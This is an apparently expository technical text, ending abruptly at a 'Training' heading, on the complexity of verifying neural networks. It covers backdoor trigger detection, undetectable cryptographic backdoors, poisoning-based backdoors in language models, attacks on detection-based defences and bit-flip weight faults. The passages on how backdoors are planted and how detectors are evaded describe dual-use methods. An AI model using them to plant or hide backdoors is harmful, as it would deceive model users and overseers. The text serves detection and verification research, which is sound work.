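This follows from a theorem about real addition that Sontag (1985) proved in *Real addition and the polynomial hierarchy*. It concerns sentences with all their quantifiers at the front, in k alternating blocks. For every fixed k, deciding whether such a sentence is true is complete for the kth level of the polynomial hierarchy. The class is Σₖᴾ if the sentence starts with "there exists" and Πₖᴾ if it starts with "for all". For k = 1, these are NP and co-NP.

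Deciding formulas over true/false variables with k alternating blocks of quantifiers is already complete for level k of the polynomial hierarchy. Real addition with k blocks is at least as hard because it can express these formulas. "There exists a" becomes "there exists a real number a such that a = 0 or a = 1, and …", while "for all a" becomes "for all real numbers a, if a = 0 or a = 1, then …".

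The other half requires showing that real numbers add no further difficulty. When k is fixed, restricting every quantifier to fractions with polynomially many digits doesn't change whether the sentence is true. Cucker and Koiran (1994) likewise found in *Computing over the reals with addition and order* that quantifying over real numbers is equivalent to quantifying over 0 and 1 when a computation uses only addition and comparison.

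Wurm's *uniform membership lemma*, from September 2026, extends Sontag's upper bound to networks whose activation functions are all piecewise linear with rational coefficients, such as ReLUs and step functions. A property with k quantifier blocks over inputs, or over perturbations added to inputs, becomes a sentence of real addition with k blocks, because the network's encoding is short and adds no alternation. Sontag's theorem then puts the property in level k of the polynomial hierarchy. For k = 1, this is the usual argument of guessing an activation pattern and solving a linear program.

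The unknowns must appear linearly in the formula. A perturbation p does, in terms such as 3(x + p), but an unknown weight w is multiplied by the variable x, which makes the term wx nonlinear.

The property's own formula must also be short. To require that a network's output not depend on the order of its inputs, Bollig lists every permutation, which gives 3,628,800 conditions for ten inputs. But any reordering is a series of swaps between neighbours, so nine conditions are enough, one for each pair of neighbours.

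The lemma gives only an upper bound on complexity. For example, "for all y there exists x with N(x) = y" has two quantifier blocks, so the lemma puts it in Π₂ᴾ, but it is in NP when the network has one output. The network is continuous, so its outputs form an interval, which contains every real number exactly when the output is unbounded above and below. An activation pattern and a direction in which the output keeps rising prove that it is unbounded above, and a second pattern and a direction in which it keeps falling prove that it is unbounded below.

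### Removing quantifiers one at a time

A direct way to decide a nested sentence is to remove its quantifiers from the inside out. For linear inequalities, the classic method is *Fourier–Motzkin elimination*. Take the earlier example in which x ranges over [0, 1] and p over [−1, 0]:

*For all x there exists p such that |x + p| ≤ 1/4.*

The inner part gives p two lower bounds, −1 and −1/4 − x, and two upper bounds, 0 and 1/4 − x. A suitable p exists exactly when each lower bound is at most each upper bound. Of the four resulting comparisons, two are always true, and the other two require x to be between −1/4 and 5/4. Every x in [0, 1] is in that range, so the sentence is true.

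In general, L lower bounds and U upper bounds produce L × U new inequalities. The eight inequalities ±x ± y ± z ≤ 1, which describe an octahedron, show how they accumulate if one keeps duplicates and redundant inequalities:

| Variable removed | Lower bounds | Upper bounds | Inequalities without the variable | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 4 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| y | 4 | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| z | 7 | 7 | 10 | 59 |

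Most of these inequalities are unnecessary. After the first step, for example, four of the 16 imply the other 12. But the count can grow much faster. If half the inequalities are lower bounds and half are upper bounds at every step, each step turns n inequalities into n²/4. Starting from eight, the totals are 16, 64, 1,024 and 262,144, or 4 · 2^(2ᵈ) after d steps. This growth is *doubly exponential* because the exponent grows exponentially.

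A single block of "there exists" over linear inequalities doesn't require elimination, since a linear program can decide it directly. Alternating "there exists" with "for all" makes this harder. To remove "for all x", one rewrites "the formula holds for all x" as "there is no x for which the formula fails". This negation turns "all these inequalities hold" into "at least one fails", so the next elimination must handle many separate cases.

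### When the number of blocks is unlimited

Sontag's theorem treats k as fixed. If the number of blocks can grow with the sentence, short sentences can describe enormous numbers.

Let D₀(x, y) mean y = 2x. Doubling twice multiplies by four, so "there exists z such that D₀(x, z) and D₀(z, y)" means y = 4x. Repeating this construction would double the formula's length each time, because it uses two copies of the previous formula. An extra "for all" makes one copy enough:

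*Dₙ₊₁(x, y): there exists z such that for all u and v, if (u, v) is (x, z) or (z, y), then Dₙ(u, v).*

Each step adds a few symbols and two quantifier blocks and squares the multiplier, which goes from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and so on. After ten steps the multiplier has 309 digits, and after twenty it has about 316,000. The fractions needed to check such a sentence may therefore be exponentially long.

Deciding all sentences of real addition takes exponential time in the worst case, even for a nondeterministic algorithm (one that can guess). This lower bound, known since 1974, doesn't depend on P ≠ NP or any other conjecture. The best general upper bounds are exponential memory and doubly exponential time. *On Time-Space Classes and Their Relation to the Theory of Real Addition* (Bruss, 1978) shows that any algorithm, even a nondeterministic one, needs either exponential memory or time of at least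 2^(εn²) for infinitely many sentence lengths n, where ε is a positive constant.

Bruss also reports a result by Leonard Berman about *alternating machines*, which can switch between accepting if some choice succeeds and accepting only if every choice succeeds. Berman showed that real addition corresponds to alternating machines that run for exponential time but make only about n such switches.

None of the network properties in Wurm's classification needs more than two blocks. Longer chains arise when a controller responds to an opponent over many rounds, as in "for every first move there exists a response such that for every second move …". T rounds produce about 2T blocks.

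### When unknowns are multiplied

Multiplication appears in a formula when the unknowns include weights, or when a generator rescales features by a latent variable. Alfred Tarski proved in the 1940s that an algorithm can still decide every sentence about the real numbers that uses addition and multiplication. Jungeblut (2024) explains in *Capturing the Computational Complexity of Geometric Problems* that current general algorithms take time doubly exponential in the number of variables. Also, no general method can remove the quantifiers and keep the formula polynomially long.

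With a fixed number of blocks, the time is singly exponential. For blocks of n₁, n₂, …, n_ω variables, and a formula with s polynomial conditions of degree at most d, Jungeblut gives the bound

*s^((n₁+1)(n₂+1)···(n_ω+1)) · d^(O(n₁)·O(n₂)···O(n_ω)).*

The exponent of s is the product of the block sizes, with one added to each, so the bound grows when the same variables are split into more alternating blocks. With ten variables, the exponent is 11 if they form one block, 36 if they form two blocks of five, and 1,024 if every variable has its own block. These are upper bounds for one algorithm, so they don't prove that each alternation must add this much work.

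Complexity theorists place these problems in a *real polynomial hierarchy*, whose first level contains ∃ℝ. According to Schaefer and colleagues, sentences with k alternating blocks and multiplication are complete for the matching level, even if the whole condition is one polynomial inequality, f(x) > 0, and every variable lies between −1 and 1. With no limit on the number of blocks, the class is called Qℝ. *Devil's Games and Qℝ* (2025) shows that certain games with real-valued moves are complete for this class.

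Until recently, the best general upper bound for a fixed number of blocks was PSPACE. *∃ℝ ⊆ CH* (Meiburg, 2026) lowered it to the *counting hierarchy* with a proof written almost entirely by ChatGPT, and OpenAI released a similar proof a week later. The first level of this hierarchy is PP, the class of problems that a randomized polynomial-time algorithm can answer correctly with probability above 1/2, by any margin. Each later level is PP with an oracle for the level before it, and all the levels lie inside PSPACE. Meiburg puts ∃ℝ in the fourth level and sentences with w blocks in level 9w + 17, which is level 35 for two blocks. These upper bounds don't provide a practical algorithm.

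### Questions about networks with two blocks

Backdoor detection is the best-known question about networks with alternating quantifiers, but several others have the same form. In this table, "near" means within a stated distance.

| Question | Formula | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Universal vulnerability | For all x there exists an input near x with a different label | In Π₂ᴾ, and complete if distance is the largest change in any input |
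| Output indistinguishability | For all x in either population there exists x′ in the other such that N(x) and N(x′) are near | Π₂ᴾ-complete |
| Smallest sufficient explanation | There exists a set of at most k inputs such that for all x′ that agree with x on it, x′ has the same label as x | Σ₂ᴾ-complete for binary inputs |
| Robust training | There exist allowed weights such that for all x′ near x, x′ has the same label as x | Σ₂ᴾ-complete at fixed precision |
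| Attack on a detection-based defence | There exists x′ near x with a different label such that for all x″ near x′, x″ has the same label as x′ | Σ₂ᴾ-complete at fixed precision |
| Network minimisation | There exists a smaller N′ such that for all x, N′(x) = N(x) | In Σ₂ᴾ if the new weights are short |

**Universal vulnerability** means that every input has an attack near it. Testers sometimes find this for all the inputs they sample. The negation is that at least one input is robust. Wurm proved the upper bound but left hardness open, noting that the attack ranges over a continuum, whereas the usual hard problems have true/false variables.

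A network can deal with the in-between values. Start from the Π₂ᴾ-complete question "for all u there exists v such that every clause is true", where u and v are lists of true/false variables. Let A allow each u-input to range from 0 to 1, but fix the v-inputs and one extra input t at 0. An attack may change every input by up to 1/8. The network works as follows:

- It reads a u-input as false up to 3/8 and as true from 5/8. Between these values it adds a bonus large enough to make up for every false clause. The bonus shrinks to zero at 1/4 and 3/4.
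- It reads a v-input as true at 1/8 and as false at −1/8. As in Wurm's earlier network, intermediate values make no more clauses true than rounding them would.
- It computes a score g, which is the number of true clauses plus the bonus, minus the number of clauses, plus 1, clipped to lie between 0 and 1. It changes the label only if both g and 8t exceed 1/2.

If the original statement is true, every allowed input has an attack. The attacker sets t to 1/8 and chooses v to satisfy the clauses, unless the bonus already makes up for any unsatisfied ones. If the statement is false, some assignment u leaves at least one clause false whatever v is. At the input that encodes this u, an attack can't move any u-input far enough to trigger the bonus, so g stays at 0 and the label never changes. Universal vulnerability is therefore Π₂ᴾ-complete for this distance.

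**Output indistinguishability** compares the sets of outputs that two populations can receive. For the network that returns the larger of its inputs, suppose one population has x₁ between 0 and 1 and x₂ = 0, while the other has x₁ = 0 and x₂ between 0 and 2. Their outputs cover [0, 1] and [0, 2]. The output 2 is at distance 1 from the first population's nearest output, so the property holds only if the tolerance δ is at least 1.

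Wurm proved that the problem is in Π₂ᴾ and conjectured that it is Π₂ᴾ-complete. A reduction using the score g from the previous construction proves the conjecture. Let u, v and an extra input s vary over the same ranges in both populations, and set t to 1 in one population and 0 in the other. The network outputs u together with the smaller of s and g + t. With t = 1, the last output is s, so the outputs fill the whole box. With t = 0, they fill it exactly when every u has a v with g = 1. If the original statement is false, some point of the box is at least 1/4 from every output of the population with t = 0, so δ = 1/8 distinguishes true statements from false ones.

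Jungeblut studied the same distance, called the *Hausdorff distance*, for sets described by polynomials. Deciding whether it is below a threshold is complete for ∀∃ℝ, the "for all, there exists" class at the second level of the real hierarchy. The proof also has to ensure that a false formula produces a positive distance. For example, "for all x there exists y with xy > 1" fails only at x = 0. Removing this point from the real line leaves a set at Hausdorff distance zero from the whole line, so the reduction first enlarges the set of counterexamples.

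Output indistinguishability, which Wurm regards as a strong privacy guarantee, compares only which outputs are possible, not how often they occur. For example, two groups could both receive credit scores from 0 to 1, with one group usually near 0.9 and the other near 0.1. The sets of outputs would be identical, yet a score would reveal a lot about someone's group.

**Smallest sufficient explanations.** A sufficient explanation for a decision is a set of input values that guarantees the decision whatever the other input values are. Suppose the maximum network labels an input "high" if its output exceeds 1.5. For the input (0.3, 1.8), x₂ = 1.8 is a sufficient explanation, because the output is then at least 1.8 for any x₁. Checking a proposed explanation is a safety query, and finding a small one adds the outer "there exists". Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that deciding whether a sufficient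 explanation with at most k inputs exists is Σ₂ᴾ-complete for networks with binary inputs.

**Robust training.** Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, compared attacking a network with training one that resists attack. Finding an attack on a ReLU classifier is NP-complete. Deciding whether some allowed weights make the classifier robust around even one input is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. In the proof, the weights represent the "there exists" variables of a true/false formula, and the inputs represent the "for all" variables. (The published definition says that if the weights are allowed, the network is robust. Any disallowed weights would satisfy this, so it should say that the weights are allowed *and* the network is robust.)

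Although the weights multiply the inputs, the problem stays in the ordinary polynomial hierarchy because both have a fixed number of bits. One can guess the weights and then treat them as constants in an ordinary robustness query. The problem is hard only if the weights are restricted. If they could all be zero, the network would give every input the same label and so would be robust. In practice, a minimum accuracy requirement rules out such a network.

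Marro and Lombardi suggest that this gap helps explain why attackers so often defeat new defences. The comparison is consistent with that pattern, but like the other hardness results, it concerns only the worst case.

**Attacks on detection-based defences.** Marro and Lombardi also describe a defence, Counter-Attack, that reverses the gap. It searches around each incoming input and raises an alarm if it finds a different label within distance ε. Suppose an attacker changes x to x′, within ε of x, and the label changes. Then x is within ε of x′ and has a different label, so an exact search around x′ always raises the alarm.

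An attacker who can make larger changes, up to some ε′ > ε, may still succeed, but has to find an x′ that has the wrong label and is surrounded by inputs with the same label. Marro and Lombardi proved that finding such an x′ is Σ₂ᴾ-hard. The problem is also in Σ₂ᴾ, since one can guess x′ and check its surroundings with a single robustness query.

The defence requires an NP-hard search for every input, and it also flags legitimate inputs that lie near a decision boundary. Faster, approximate attacks can replace the exact search, but they may miss a nearby input with another label. On small image classifiers, a pool of seven such attacks overestimated the distance to the decision boundary by an average of 2.04 to 4.65 percent.

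The complexity class of network minimisation depends on how the question is phrased. "Is there a smaller network that computes the same function as N?" has the form "there exists a smaller N′ such that for all x, N′ and N agree on x", which belongs to Σ₂ᴾ. "Is N already as small as possible?" is its negation, "for all smaller N′ there exists x on which N′ and N differ", which belongs to Π₂ᴾ. Wurm's summary table gives the first form but lists the class as Π₂ᴾ, which fits the second.

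Both upper bounds assume that the smaller network's weights have polynomially many digits, so that one can write them down and check equivalence with a co-NP query. Wurm notes that nobody has shown how to remove this assumption. Without it, the weights become real unknowns that multiply the network's values, and the uniform membership lemma no longer applies.

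## Why is detecting a backdoor trigger harder than certifying robustness?

A backdoored network works normally on ordinary inputs but gives an answer the attacker chose when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In an image classifier, the trigger is often a small patch of fixed pixels. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) gives the example of a sticker that makes the network classify any traffic sign as a green light.

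Certifying robustness means proving that no small change to a given image changes its label, which takes one quantifier block. Detecting a trigger takes two:

*There exists a patch p such that for all x in A, the network assigns x to class j once p has overwritten part of x.*

The same patch has to work for every input. Wurm fixes the target class j and the patch's position. This loses little generality, because a scanner can repeat the check for each class and position. For a 3 × 3 patch in a 28 × 28 image with ten classes, that means 6,760 checks.

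The definition differs from the everyday idea of a backdoor in two ways. It doesn't require that anyone planted the trigger, so a network that assigns every input to class j satisfies it with any patch. It also requires the trigger to work on every x in A, while the planted triggers that Wang and colleagues studied worked on 97 to 99.9 percent of test images. A network could therefore have an effective backdoor even if a proof shows that no patch meets the exact definition.

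### From a two-block formula to a patch

Wurm proves that the problem is Σ₂ᴾ-complete for ReLU networks when each patch value comes from a finite set, such as 0 and 1. It belongs to Σ₂ᴾ because one can guess the patch and then check it with a safety query. For hardness, Wurm starts from statements of the form "there exists u such that for all v, ψ is true". Here u and v are lists of true/false variables, and ψ joins groups of three literals with "or", where "and" joins the literals inside each group. Deciding such statements is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. The translation has four steps:

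1. Negate ψ. The result is a 3-SAT formula with some number m of clauses. The original statement is true exactly when some u leaves at least one clause false whatever v is.
2. Build M, Wurm's clause-counting network from the earlier hardness proofs. As before, intermediate inputs never beat 0s and 1s.
3. Build a classifier with two classes. Class 1 gets the score M and class 2 the constant score m − 1/2, so class 2 wins unless M reaches m − 1/2.
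4. Let the patch cover the u-inputs, with 0 and 1 as its allowed values, and make class 2 the target.

A patch that always produces class 2 is then an assignment u for which no v makes every clause true, and the original statement is true exactly when such a u exists.

For example, the statement "there exists u such that for all v, u or not v" is true because u can be true. The negation of "u or not v" is "not u, and v", which has two clauses, so class 2 has a constant score of 1.5.

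| Patch value u | Input v | M | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Patch 1 is a trigger because M never exceeds 1 when u is 1. Patch 0 produces class 2 on some inputs, but not when v = 1.

### What the theorem rules out

A complete robustness verifier solves a co-NP-complete problem, so it can serve as an oracle for NP. If a polynomial-time procedure could settle every trigger question by calling such a verifier polynomially many times, all of Σ₂ᴾ would lie in P with an NP oracle, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to that class. This holds even if each call takes no time and depends on earlier answers.

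A scanner can still use exponentially many calls to try every patch, which may be feasible for small patches. Nine black-or-white pixels give 512 patches per position, but with 256 grey levels they give 2⁷², or about 5 × 10²¹. For any fixed number of pixels, the number of patches is polynomial in the number of allowed values, so the hardness result requires patches that grow with the problem. A solver can also alternate between proposing a patch and looking for an input that defeats it, which may finish quickly on some networks but take exponentially many rounds on others.

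The theorem also doesn't establish how hard detection is for typical networks. Its hard instances encode logical formulas, their patches may cover a large share of the inputs, and A contains every possible input. A trained network with a small planted trigger could be much easier to examine, particularly if planting the trigger left statistical traces. The theorem doesn't apply to detectors that sometimes miss a trigger or raise a false alarm.

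### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Cryptography gives a different kind of negative result. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can deliver a classifier that no polynomial-time test distinguishes from an honestly trained one. The result has two versions, under different assumptions.

In the first version, the tester can run the model but not inspect it. This version applies to every training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Without the attacker's secret key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ.

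In the second version, the tester sees all the weights and the training data. This version covers two specific training methods, both for networks with one hidden layer of random features. For cosine activations, Goldwasser and colleagues assume that certain integer lattice problems are hard in the worst case. For ReLUs, they assume that sparse principal component analysis is hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm can detect a faint planted pattern in random data.

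Neither this result nor Wurm's theorem implies the other. A Σ₂ᴾ-complete problem can still be easy on almost every network encountered in practice, so the theorem doesn't give a way to build backdoors that are hard to find. A fast solver for NP problems would break all of the cryptographic assumptions, but by the theorem, trigger detection stays hard even with such a solver as an oracle (again unless the hierarchy collapses). The backdoors also differ. In the second version, the key is a small change that flips the label of any input, whichever of two labels it had. Wurm's triggers are patches that send every input to one class, so even a perfect detector for them could miss this key.

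A common kind of backdoor can't have this cryptographic protection. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. To install such a backdoor, a training procedure must learn from labelled examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install the backdoor this way either.

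Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters matched this. For a learnable rule, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together, while for a cryptographically hard rule both stayed at chance. But the argument assumes the defender has a representative sample of labelled triggers, and someone inspecting a suspicious model usually has none. Kaneko also distinguishes reconstructing the rule from detecting that a backdoor exists, and the theorem covers only reconstruction.

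### Patches with real values

Wurm's reduction stops working if patch values can be any real numbers. The network M gives "u" a positive value only when the input is above 1/2, and "not u" a positive value only when it is below 1/2. At exactly 1/2 both are zero, so the attacker can avoid choosing a truth value. Wurm's example is the single clause "u or not u or u". Every truth value satisfies it, so neither 0 nor 1 is a trigger. But with the patch value 1/2, M outputs 0, class 2 wins with its score of 1/2, and the network appears to have a backdoor.

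The same thing happens with two variables. The statement "there exists u such that for all v, u equals v" is false. Its negation has the clauses "u or v" and "not u or not v". If the patch is 0, the input v = 1 makes both clauses true, and if the patch is 1, v = 0 does. If the patch is 1/2, the clauses reduce to "v" and "not v", which can't both be positive. M is then at most 1 for every v, which is below the 1.5 for class 2.

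Wurm proves that the real-valued problem is still in Σ₂ᴾ but lists its hardness as open, since a proof would have to defeat this abstention. A small change to the network does that. For each patched input z, let

*t(z) = ReLU(z) − 2·ReLU(z − 1/2) + ReLU(z − 1).*

This function is zero at 0 and 1 and rises to 1/2 at z = 1/2. We then add 2m·t(z) to the score of class 1 for every patched input.

If every patch of 0s and 1s has some input that makes all m clauses true, then no real-valued patch is a trigger either, because the input that defeats its rounded version also defeats the original. Using the original patch instead of the rounded one lowers each clause's value by at most 2t(z), where z is the value behind one of its true literals. The added terms make up for the resulting drop in M, so class 1 scores at least m and wins. These terms are zero at 0 and 1, so genuine triggers still work.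 In the two-variable example, the patch 1/2 now gives class 1 an extra 2 points, which is enough to beat 1.5.

The real-valued version is therefore also Σ₂ᴾ-complete, so letting the patch vary continuously doesn't make the worst case easier. The two versions are still different problems, because a network can have a real-valued trigger but no trigger made of 0s and 1s.

### Gradient search and spurious triggers

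Neural Cleanse, the detector that Wang and colleagues published in 2019, searches continuously. For each class it looks for the smallest pattern that sends clean sample images to that class. It changes each pixel x to

*(1 − m)·x + m·Δ,*

where Δ is the pattern's colour and the mask value m, here between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the pattern covers the image. Gradient descent adjusts m and Δ to achieve misclassification on more than 99 percent of the images while keeping the total of the mask values small. The detector then compares the sizes it found for all the classes. A class that needs an unusually small pattern probably has a planted shortcut, so the detector flags any class whose size lies far enough below the median.

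It flagged all six backdoored models in the tests and none of the clean versions. In two of the backdoored models it also flagged classes that had no backdoor, 23 in one and one in the other. The recovered patterns worked on at least 97.5 percent of images, but some looked quite unlike the planted ones. For one face recogniser, the attacker's square had a total mask value of 3,481, while the recovered pattern had a value of 311 and lay elsewhere in the image. Wang and colleagues explain that a network may not learn the exact trigger and that their search favours small patterns.

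Other spurious triggers appear for classes that nobody attacked. Wurm suggests that continuous search may be finding values that no real trigger could have, such as the 1/2 above. That example doesn't transfer well to ordinary images, because an 8-bit pixel can take the value 128/255, which is close enough to 1/2 to work as a trigger in both examples. The restriction to discrete values would matter more for black-and-white stickers, or for text, where a trigger must consist of whole tokens. Neural Cleanse also allows a mask value of 1/2, which makes the pattern half transparent, and an opaque patch can't be half transparent.

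Another, simpler explanation is that the recovered patterns exploit what the network has properly learned about a class. *Pick your Poison* (2023) found that Neural Cleanse can produce highly successful triggers for any class, including clean ones. On one set of small photographs, the trigger recovered for "airplane" resembled an actual airplane. Restricting the pixel values wouldn't remove such a pattern. Wurm reports no experiment that separates the two explanations. One could round the recovered patterns to permitted values, make them opaque and see how many still work.

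### Replacing "for all" with a sample

Neural Cleanse can't prove that a network has no trigger, because gradient descent may overlook one. In *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, Pham and Sun (2022) aim for a proof with a statistical component. They choose K images at random and check whether any single patch works on all of them. For a fixed list of images, "for all" is K conditions joined by "and", so the question has a single "there exists" block. Their verifier computes sound bounds on the network for each image and patch position, then uses a solver to check whether any patch values can satisfy all K conditions at once.

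The statistical step extends this beyond the sample. A trigger that works on 90 percent of images works on all five images in a random group at least 59 percent of the time. So if the verifier proves that more than 41 percent of random groups of five have no common trigger, no trigger works on 90 percent of images. A sequential test determines when enough groups support this conclusion. For one small digit classifier and the target class 0, the test required 95 groups.

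Pham and Sun first tested the verifier alone on 51 clean digit classifiers, each with ten possible targets. In 455 of the 510 cases, they proved that no 3 × 3 patch worked on all of the images chosen from the first 100 in the test set. This is a weak guarantee, since a trigger that works on 97 percent of images has only about a 5 percent chance of working on all 100 images in a random sample.

Pham and Sun ran the full statistical procedure on six networks with 10 or 50 neurons per hidden layer. At a success rate of 90 percent and with groups of five, it ruled out triggers for all ten targets in three networks and for nine targets in a fourth. Larger groups or a lower success rate often led to timeouts. At 80 percent, the search also found triggers for two targets in a clean network. Pham and Sun suspect that these are universal adversarial perturbations, single changes that happen to fool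 a network on most images.

In a separate test on 45 networks trained on poisoned data, a search recovered the exact white square used as the trigger in 33. The poisoning had failed to plant a backdoor in the other 12, so the search found every working backdoor. However, the search was given the square's size and used only images on which the square was known to work, and a real inspector would have neither advantage.

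### Detection results from 2026

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises a research programme that the US intelligence community's research agency began in 2019. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion, which works backward from a model to a trigger as Neural Cleanse does, arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models. Analysing the weights is faster and works best on small models when clean ones are available for comparison. Methods that worked on images often failed on text. The programme also found "natural" trojans, weaknesses that clean models acquire from misleading patterns in their data, which make it harder to tell a flawed model from a sabotaged one. The researchers consider trojan detection in large language models unsolved, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger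 can be an abstract concept.

Some detectors for language models have since done well on simpler triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives results for Microsoft's scanner Trigger in the Haystack, which extracts candidate triggers from training examples that a model has memorised. The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed output, and none of 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20 percent. The scanner has no formal guarantee and mainly targets fixed phrases.

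*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a trigger defined by meaning, an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt, one was related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about a book title that would not have activated the backdoor.

A scanner may not need to find the attacker's own phrase to detect a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that backdoored language models also responded to trigger words other than the planted ones. These extra triggers give a scanner more chances to show that a trigger exists, but blocking the one it finds may leave others working.

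Weight analysis can avoid the search for a trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) scores how unusual a model's fine-tuning weight changes are compared with those of clean models. The method flagged every backdoor in the study, but in one test it also flagged two of six clean models because they had trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes removed both false alarms, and the method still caught all 50 backdoored models in that test. The margin was smaller on other model families, and for one of them the threshold came from a single clean model.

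A defender who already has inputs containing the trigger faces an easier task, because the data supplies the patch that the defender would otherwise have to search for to resolve the outer "there exists". *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) examines which nodes of a ReLU network are active on such data, and finds it is enough for 1 percent of the samples to contain the trigger.

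## What if the unknowns are the model's own weights?

In every question so far, the unknowns were inputs or patterns written onto inputs, and the weights were constants. Each query that Ladner and colleagues ran in the 2026 competition also had a fixed network. But weights can change after training. An attacker can flip bits in a memory chip by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows (Rowhammer), and radiation can flip bits in aircraft. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, give the example of an 8-bit weight of 85 that becomes −43 when its top bit flips. In 32-bit floating-point format, one flipped bit can turn 0.078125 into 1.25 × 2¹²⁴. Analog accelerators store weights as physical quantities, which gives every weight a small error. Engineers also change weights to patch a network that has failed certification.

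### Why unknown weights change the arithmetic

Let W be the set of weights within the tolerance, and N_w the network with weights w. The violation query becomes

*there exist w in W and x in A such that N_w(x) is outside B.*

When the weights are unknown, the formula still has one quantifier block, but the weights now multiply the unknown inputs and hidden activations. After two layers the formula contains polynomial terms such as w₂w₁x, so it is no longer in the theory of real addition.

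In the earlier network that returns the larger of two inputs, x₂ reaches the output through two weights that both equal 1. If every weight can be off by 5 percent, the output can reach 1.05 · 1.05 · 2 = 2.205, which exceeds the limit of 2.1. If the error is at most 2 percent, the maximum is about 2.08 and the constraint holds.

Wurm proves that this violation query is ∃ℝ-complete, even for networks whose nodes all compute the identity function. If the weights were fixed, one linear program would answer the query for these networks, so the increase in complexity does not come from the ReLU.

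Tighter tolerances don't make the problem easier in the worst case. For a network with P stored weights, it stays ∃ℝ-complete even if every tolerance is at most 1/Pᶜ, for any fixed c. With c = 2 and 1,000 weights, this bound is one millionth. Soltanalian's theorem about random noise covers a different case, in which the noise is added once and the verifier is then given the resulting weights.

### Forcing a · b = 1

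Wurm starts from a problem that Abrahamsen, Miltzow and Seiferth proved ∃ℝ-complete in 2020. Each variable lies in a given short interval between 1/2 and 2, and each constraint has the form a + b = c or a · b = 1. These two forms are enough to express multiplication. The reciprocal of 1/a − 1/(a + 1) is a² + a, which gives a², and then ab = ((a + b)² − a² − b²)/2. (A full proof also has to keep every value within range.)

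The network has a single input, fixed at 1, so an edge from the input with weight a leads to a node with value a. A sum constraint is already a linear equation between such nodes. For a · b = 1, Wurm adds a stored weight q that the network reads on two edges:

- An edge from node a to a new node m, so that m = q · a.
- An edge from the input to a new node o, so that o = q.

An output counts as unsafe if o = b and m = 1. The first equation forces q = b, so the second requires a · b = 1.

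Suppose a is within 0.01 of 1.25, and b and q are within 0.01 of 0.8. The weights a = 1.25 and b = q = 0.8 give o = 0.8 and m = 1, which is unsafe. If b = 0.81 instead, o = b requires q = 0.81, and m is 1.0125. With only the edge to m, q could stay at 0.8 whatever b was, and the output would not test the product a · b.

Now suppose a and b can take any real value from 1/2 to 2 and must also satisfy b + b = a. Together with a · b = 1, this gives 2b² = 1, so b = 1/√2 and a = √2. The only fault that makes the network unsafe has irrational weights, which no finite list of digits can describe exactly. When the weights are fixed instead, an unsafe ReLU network always has a short counterexample.

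The certifier's question is whether the network is safe for all weights in W and all inputs in A. For ReLU networks, Wurm proves it complete for ∀ℝ, the class of problems whose complements are in ∃ℝ. The proof adds up the errors in all the equations, which for the example are

*|o − b| + |m − 1|.*

Two ReLUs compute each absolute value. If the constraint requires the total to be positive, the network is safe under every fault exactly when the equations have no solution.

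Wurm leaves the identity case open because identity nodes can't compute absolute values, but squaring the errors works instead. For example, (qa − 1)² = q²a² − 2qa + 1, and a chain of edges that uses q and a twice each computes q²a². An identity network can therefore output the sum of the squared errors, so this case is also ∀ℝ-complete, although the network may have to use some weights more than twice.

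### Weights read once, and single faults

Wurm also leaves open what happens if the network reads every stored weight on only one edge and each weight has its own tolerance. The query then returns to NP. Suppose a weight w between l and u multiplies a hidden activation h, which is never negative in a ReLU network. Since w appears nowhere else, one can replace the product wh with a new variable c and require

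*l·h ≤ c ≤ u·h.*

Any c in this range comes from an allowed weight, which is c/h if h ≠ 0 and any allowed weight if h = 0. The conditions are linear again. A negative input reverses the inequalities, so one guesses the inputs' signs along with the activation pattern and then solves a linear program. In the example with 5 percent tolerance, this gives h₂ ≤ 1.05x₂ and c ≤ 1.05h₂, so the maximum is again 2.205.

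This limits what the theorem implies for mixed-integer solvers. Wurm warns that adding the weights as variables to the usual encoding produces products, and that no polynomial-size reformulation can remove them unless NP = ∃ℝ. The warning applies to convolutional networks, which reuse each weight across the image. It does not apply to a fully connected network that processes one input with independent errors in its weights, because the inequalities above fit directly into a mixed-integer program. But it does apply to comparing two runs of such a network, because both runs use the same faulty weights.

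When weights are shared, a solver can split their ranges into smaller intervals and bound the output on each, or it can use relaxations designed for polynomials. Wurm notes that these methods lack the completeness of mixed-integer programming.

The other open case is a single faulty weight w, which the network may use many times. This case is also in NP. A nondeterministic algorithm can guess the activation pattern, which leaves conditions that are linear in every unknown except w. If these conditions have a solution for some w, they have one at a vertex, where enough constraints hold with equality to determine all the other unknowns. The algorithm guesses these constraints and solves for the other unknowns as ratios of polynomials in w. This leaves a system of polynomial inequalities in one variable, which it can decide in polynomial time. The same argument works for any fixed number of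 faulty weights.

### Training

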